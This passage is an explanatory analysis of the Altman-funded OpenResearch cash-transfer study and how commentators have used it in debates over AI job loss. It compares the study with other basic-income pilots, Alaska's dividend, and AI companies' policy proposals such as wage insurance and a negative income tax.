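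The blog post's main objection is that a public stake would give everyone an interest in AI companies' profits. A government that relied on the dividends might be slower to regulate the companies paying them. Altman sees part of this effect as an advantage, as he did with the American Equity Fund. A fund that held shares in the whole economy would weaken both effects.

President Donald Trump was interested, telling reporters in June that AI executives would soon visit the White House to discuss "a partnership with the American public". His administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's policy priorities without mentioning a wealth fund. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was writing mainly about safety rules, so the omission does not show that OpenAI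 had dropped the idea.

### Did the study change his mind?

In the remarks JBizNews quotes, Altman does not link his change of view to the study's results, although the article suggests a link by presenting the two together. In the other published interviews and extracts, he cites the direction of AI, his wish to give people something that grows in value, and their need to have a role.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the results caused this shift. Altman had been proposing to share ownership since 2017, three years before the trial's first payments. He suggested universal basic compute before the results were public, although the payments had ended seven months earlier and he may have heard something about the findings. Some later findings, such as the gains in happiness that faded after the first year, would have fit an argument against relying on cash. But the study could not have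 shown that compute or shares would work better, because it gave everyone cash.

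## What have commentators concluded about AI job loss, and does it follow?

The OpenResearch study did not measure AI-driven job displacement. Its payments ended in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it enrolled people because their incomes were low, whether or not they had lost a job. Commentators began using it as evidence about AI on 22 July 2024, the day the first results came out, and have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

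### How commentators read the first results

The technology site Gizmodo drew the gloomiest conclusion. Its article, *Sam Altman-Funded Study Finds UBI Won't Save Us From AI*, relies mainly on the findings that the cash did not get people better jobs and did not significantly increase education or training. Both findings still stand, but they concern whether cash helps low-paid workers move up. Someone whose occupation has disappeared first needs to pay the rent, and Gizmodo accepts that recipients used the money for that. The article also says the payments "could never act as a replacement for a job", which is right, but the size of the payment makes that clear without a trial.

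The journalist Eduardo Porter estimates the cost of a universal basic income in *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges*. Paying every American adult $53,000 a year, the median worker's earnings, would cost over $14 trillion, or about 45 per cent of GDP. Paying them $12,000 would cost about $3.2 trillion, a tenth of GDP. That would still be a huge programme, but the payments would fall far short of replacing most people's wages.

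Six weeks after the results came out, Gerena, the head of a nonprofit that runs guaranteed income programmes, UpTogether, complained that many reporters and pundits had taken the study to show that cash makes people "less productive" (Gerena, 2024, *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*). He accepted that recipients worked and earned slightly less, but objected to treating this as laziness. Coverage was more varied than he suggests. For example, DiFeliciantonio's 2024 story in the San Francisco Chronicle was headlined "Study: Universal income helps job seekers".

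Gerena calls the drop slight, based on the 2024 estimate that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be employed, but the current estimate is about twice that. He also argues that people deserve to get by on one job, but Vivalt and colleagues found that most of the reduction came from people having no job at all, not from people giving up a second one. The rest of his argument is that poor people should be able to afford some leisure and time with their children, which is a value judgment that employment figures can't disprove.

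The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that funded some early American pilots, declared in *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income's Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024) that "guaranteed income works" and translated the drop in employment into about eight fewer days of work a year. The revised estimate would make it about 15. Either average is misleading, because few recipients simply took an extra week or two off. Instead, about four more people in every hundred were out of work at any given time. The group attributed the lost hours largely to family, errands and medical care, but in the study's time diaries the largest share went to leisure.

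Plum and Dasgupta (2024), in *Labor or leisure?*, an article for The Conversation, concluded that a UBI might improve well-being but not productivity. The study supports the conclusion about productivity more than the one about well-being. Recipients had more leisure but no better jobs or training, and they were happier only in the first year. The article's better evidence on well-being comes from a pilot in Finland. Plum and Dasgupta did not treat the results as settling the debate over AI, and thought such payments might soon become necessary.

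In the Vox article *Artificial intelligence isn't a good argument for basic income*, Oshan Jarow (2024) separated basic income from AI, arguing that the study showed benefits of cash "that have nothing to do with AI". This conclusion fits the evidence best, since people who think better-stocked kitchens and more choice over work are worth paying for can support a guaranteed income without predicting anything about technology. That reasoning holds for modest payments. A payment large enough to live on would be so expensive that few governments would consider it unless they expected wages to disappear, so the case for it does depend on a forecast.

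Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, was more cautious than most of the people citing it. According to TechSpot, she told Business Insider that basic income payments help in many ways but have "clear limitations".

### The argument in late 2026

Al Jazeera returned to the study on 26 November 2026, in an explainer on whether UBI could solve mass unemployment caused by AI. Four days later the Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity, published a response by Matu Mureithi, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026). According to Mureithi, the explainer cited the small drop in hours, the spending on essentials, the lack of improvement in physical health and the well-being gains that faded. It also quoted the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs no longer give consumers money to spend, something else must, or businesses will run out of customers.

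Mureithi thinks the results challenge "simplistic claims" that cash inevitably makes people unwilling to work. They do, since about 59 per cent of recipients were working, compared with 63 per cent of the control group. But a policy can cause a harmful drop in employment without making everyone quit, and Mureithi mentions only hours worked, not the drop in employment.

In the response, Mureithi is more pointed about who is promoting basic income, warning that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance of disruption while a few owners keep the gains. This worry has some basis. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, another article for the network, Knight (2026) wrote approvingly that AI executives see basic income as a source of consumer demand and political stability. Mureithi's warning fits Elon Musk's promise of a "universal high income" better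 than it fits Altman, who now prefers shared ownership to cash alone. It also gives no reason to distrust the trial, whose results were in several ways disappointing for Altman, who funded it.

Two weeks earlier, in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, Mureithi had asked whether basic income should compensate people for lost jobs or give everyone a share of the wealth AI creates. The answer affects how much the study matters. A drop in employment counts against cash if the aim is to get displaced people back to work, but if the aim is to share wealth, it is a drawback to allow for, as governments do when generous pensions lead some people to retire earlier.

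### Extra income is different from a lost wage

The study's payments came on top of whatever participants earned, whereas someone who loses a job to AI loses the wages from it. Some of these workers would also have earned too much to join the trial, such as a paralegal who lives alone and earned $60,000.

| Person | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant, with earnings unchanged | $29,900 | $41,900 | +40% |
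| Paralegal whose $12,000 a year starts when she loses her job | $60,000 | $12,000 | −80% |
| Paralegal who was already receiving a universal $12,000 | $72,000 | $12,000 | −83% |

These figures leave out taxes, savings and unemployment benefits. The $12,000 payment replaces 20 per cent of the paralegal's salary. If the scheme is universal and already running, she was getting that money before she was laid off, so her payment does not rise when she loses her job.

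The study measured how people behave when they become better off, but the paralegal has become much worse off. Even with the payment, she has a strong reason to look for work. The payment might let her search for longer than she could without it, since recipients' spells without a job lasted almost a month longer in the trial. But those recipients were looking for work while the economy recovered from the pandemic. If AI has taken over most paralegal work, an extra month of searching may not lead to a job like her old one.

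The Finnish pilot that Plum and Dasgupta describe came closer to her situation. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions, so they kept the money if they found work. The payments raised employment slightly. But participants could still find jobs, and Finland was testing whether the money would encourage them to take low-paid or temporary ones.

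### If there are not enough jobs

Suppose 100 people want to work and employers have 100 jobs. If four people decide not to work because they receive cash, four jobs go unfilled and the economy produces less. Now suppose AI has reduced the number of jobs to 80. If four of the 100 stop looking for work, employers can still fill all 80 jobs, and the number of people who want work but can't find it falls from 20 to 16. A trial with few recipients could show a drop in employment in both cases, because it compares recipients with a control group and does not track who takes the jobs that recipients turn down.

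This makes the study's main negative result much less worrying if there is a lasting shortage of jobs. The result matters more if AI destroys some jobs and creates others. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number to appear, according to Mureithi. People would then need to retrain and move to new employers, and a payment that slowed them down could leave vacancies unfilled and workers with less experience. The example also assumes that the remaining 96 people can do the 80 jobs, but former paralegals, for instance, couldn't fill a hospital's nursing vacancies without retraining.

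### What paying 1,000 people could not show

The trial put about $12 million a year into the economies of two states, far too little to affect the general level of rents, food prices or wages. A shop can replace one cashier who turns down a bad shift, but if a UBI let every cashier do so, the shop may have to raise pay or install more machines. If it installed machines, the payment would speed up the automation it was meant to cushion. Funding a UBI by taxing wages would also reduce what people earn from each hour of work, so they might work less for a reason that the trial deliberately excluded.

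Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) gives an example of how a payment to a few people can work differently from a universal one. A woman in a Google-funded pilot in the San Francisco Bay Area received about $1,300 a month. Her mother and sister moved in with her, partly because she thought the money would make it possible. Under a universal scheme, all three would have received payments and might have chosen to live apart.

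Social norms would probably take longest to change. The trial's recipients lived among people who still needed wages, and they knew their payments would stop after three years. Few people would abandon a career under those conditions. People who grew up expecting a payment for life might think differently about jobs, training and neighbours who do not work. They might also use the security to study for longer, so both the size and direction of the effect are uncertain.

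### Evidence from other pilots and Alaska

Other American pilots could help show whether the OpenResearch results were unusual. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Together they gave $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 were randomised trials with published employment results.

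On average, those 30 trials raised the share of recipients in work by 0.8 percentage points. The individual results ranged from a drop of 18.9 points to a rise of 20, and half the trials had 151 recipients or fewer. In the four largest, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points:

| Trial | Recipients | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4.0 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
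| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5.0 points |

The +0.8 average gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202. Weighting the trials by number of recipients changes the average to about −0.4. However, larger trials are not necessarily more reliable. The Los Angeles trial lost track of 55 per cent of its participants, while OpenResearch retained nearly all of its participants.

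Advocates often cite the small pilots. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*, Mureithi summarises an article that uses Alaska and Stockton, California, as evidence against the idea that cash discourages work. The estimated employment gain in Stockton was 7 percentage points, but the trial had only 131 recipients and a control group of 200. With groups that small, chance alone can easily move the difference by about 11 points either way, so the result is compatible with a drop in employment as large as the one OpenResearch found.

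Alaska is more useful because its payments are permanent and go to almost everyone. The Alaska Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly dividend that depends on the state's oil revenue. Corinth and Mayhew describe the evidence on work as mixed. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found no effect on labour supply, while Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) found that a 10 per cent rise in income from the dividend could reduce labour supply by up to 1.5 per cent for men and 1.8 per cent for married women. The same calculation for the OpenResearch study gives a 1.8 per cent fall in employment. The Alaskan results range from no effect to roughly the size of the OpenResearch effect, and neither suggests that people stop working in large numbers when everyone gets a permanent payment.

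The evidence from Alaska is limited in two ways. The dividend has usually been only one or two thousand dollars a year, too little to live on. Alaskans also receive it in an economy that still has jobs, and spending it may create more.

Corinth and Mayhew also warn that every trial in their review took place at least partly during or soon after the pandemic. One study of the 2021 child tax credit suggests that parents cut back on work unusually sharply in response to extra income at that time. If so, the trials may exaggerate how much extra income reduces work. They add that even a trial in normal times might not predict behaviour in a labour market that AI had transformed.

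### How recent proposals treat cash

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, first proposes tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If the paralegal found work at $40,000, full wage insurance would pay her $20,000 a year, more than the trial's payments, but it would pay her nothing if she found no work. Amodei would turn to UBI or universal capital accounts if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, and would fund basic income by taxing relevant companies or capital gains.

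Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* follows a similar order. It proposes measures such as wage insurance and training at about 5 per cent unemployment, and prioritises larger unemployment benefits at 10 per cent. It mentions basic income only as a possibility if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research, including major trials of public policies. That money could pay for an experiment that enrols people after they have lost their jobs, which this debate lacks.

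Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute in September to discuss the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking (Constantin, 2026, in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) compare how eleven policies would affect people's welfare, resilience, agency and democratic power, how well the policies would hold up in different scenarios, and whether governments could carry them out. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 measures and favours a phased plan built around a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and withdraws the money gradually as earnings rise.

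Amodei's essay does not cite the OpenResearch study, and the abstract of the DeepMind paper does not mention it. The study would be of limited help in evaluating a negative income tax, because its payments did not shrink as people earned more. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and takes back 50 cents for each dollar earned. A paralegal earning $60,000 gets nothing, but she gets the full $12,000 if she loses her job, when she needs it. If she then takes a part-time job paying $10,000, her payment falls to $7,000, so she is only $5,000 better off for working. The American negative income tax experiments directly tested how people respond to that reduction, but they date from the 1970s and involved only 8,700 people.
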